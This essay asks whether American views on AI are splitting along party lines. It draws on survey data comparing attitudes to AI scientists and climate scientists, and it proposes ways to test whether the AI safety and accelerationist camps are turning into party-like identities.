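Over the past few decades, climate change has become an issue on which an American's party often predicts their opinion. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) examined whether the same had happened to AI. They asked national samples of American adults to rate scientists on a five-point scale for 13 items, including competence, bias and benefit to the country.

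| Scientists rated | Year | Gap between liberals and conservatives | Variation that ideology explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 2023 | 1.32 points | 31% |
| Scientists in general | 2025 | 0.85 points | 17% |
| AI scientists | 2024 | 0.48 points | 7% |
| AI scientists | 2025 | 0.28 points | 2% |

The party gap was small, but AI scientists were trusted less than scientists in general, scoring 2.97 for trustworthiness in 2025 compared with 3.56. People's ideology and choice of news together explained 49% of the variation in their views of climate scientists but only 7% for AI scientists. We would expect this if Americans learn their party's positions from politicians and the media and had not yet learned one about AI scientists, although the study can't show that news coverage caused anyone's views. Dror Walter, the study's lead author, said that AI had not become politicised,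 "at least not yet", in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

Eight months later, in October 2025, Democrats and Republicans were still about equally worried. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. Answers differed more by age, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 giving that answer, compared with 44% of those aged 65 or over.

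The parties differed more on what the government should do, with 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supporting federal funding for AI research. Among people with incomes below $35,000, 46% supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 68% of those with incomes of $200,000 or more. Weeden and Kurzban might attribute this to interests, since richer people are more likely to own shares in technology companies, but richer people also tend to have more education, which was also associated with greater support.

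*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, found a clearer party divide when it surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain or lose from AI. People who thought AI would replace workers and harm consumers tended to want regulations or bans to protect jobs, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). Both sets of beliefs aligned with existing party preferences.

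These findings are compatible. Democrats and Republicans can be equally afraid of AI and still disagree about whom it will hurt and whether the government should intervene, because the parties already disagree about regulation and business. Party would then affect people's policy preferences more than their beliefs about danger. Dolan expects AI to become part of existing political debates rather than create a new political divide.

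None of this shows that voters moved apart in 2026. Borwein and her colleagues published their study that year, but an earlier version was online by September 2025. The gap that Walter and colleagues measured shrank between 2024 and 2025. The signs of party division in 2026 come mainly from politicians and campaign groups. The Verge reports that the left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a pause in building data centres, while the Trump administration has opposed strict AI rules. Voters often follow their party's leaders, so repeating the 2025 surveys after the midterm elections would be a good test of whether voters have divided too.

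### When a camp starts to resemble a party

Some AI communities don't fit neatly into the professional column of the first table. The AI safety community is more like a church than a profession in how much a member can lose by changing her mind. People in it may share homes, friends and partners as well as donors, and many joined because they thought it was the right thing to do. A researcher who decides that AI is fairly safe could lose her job, her housemates' respect and the feeling that her work matters. A chemist who changes her mind about a drug rarely risks so much of her private life.

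The same could be true of founders and investors who work, socialise and invest together, or of critics whose friends and readers expect them to attack the industry. But a close community doesn't have to punish dissent. Effective altruists say they value following the evidence, so a member who changes her mind might gain respect. Researchers could check this by comparing how the community treats members who became less worried about AI and members who became more worried. If only the less worried members stopped receiving grants and invitations, the community would be protecting a position rather than rewarding open-mindedness. Among accelerationists, the equivalent sign would be that only members who became more worried lost them.

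The labels for the camps could also become like party labels. "Doomer" is mostly an insult for people who fear an AI catastrophe, although some have adopted it. Some supporters of faster development happily call themselves accelerationists. On Tajfel and Turner's account, even an insult could become part of people's self-image over time.

One sign of this would be that people's views on unrelated AI questions became correlated. Whether AI could cause extinction has little to do with whether companies should pay artists for training data. Suppose that half of all researchers think extinction is a serious risk and half think companies should pay. If the two opinions are unrelated, about 25% of researchers will hold both. If 45% hold both, another 45% must hold neither, and anyone who knows a researcher's opinion on one question can guess the other correctly 90% of the time. Distrust of AI companies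 could produce some of this correlation without any group loyalty, so anyone testing for group loyalty would need to compare several pairs of questions.

Better evidence would come from changing who appears to support a proposal. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found that students judged a welfare policy mainly by which party supposedly backed it, even when its content contradicted their own views. Researchers could show people the full text of an AI licensing law, telling some that Anthropic supported it and others that Andreessen Horowitz did. Some difference in their opinions would be reasonable, because a company's support is a clue to a law's effects. But if most people's opinions reversed depending on the named supporter, they would be judging the law much as Cohen's students judged the welfare policy.

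If the hostility between AI camps were like that between political parties, it would extend beyond arguments about AI. Accelerationists might refuse to share a flat with a doomer, or safety advocates might reject an equally qualified accelerationist for a job that had nothing to do with AI. People would also keep their camp's label out of loyalty after changing their minds about the danger.

The labels would influence people much more if they lined up with the national parties. If Republicans came to favor faster development and Democrats came to favor caution, a Republican who feared extinction would face pressure from other Republicans to worry less. A survey that followed people who disagreed with their party for several years could show whether they changed their party or their view of AI. If most of them changed their view of AI, party would be the stronger identity.
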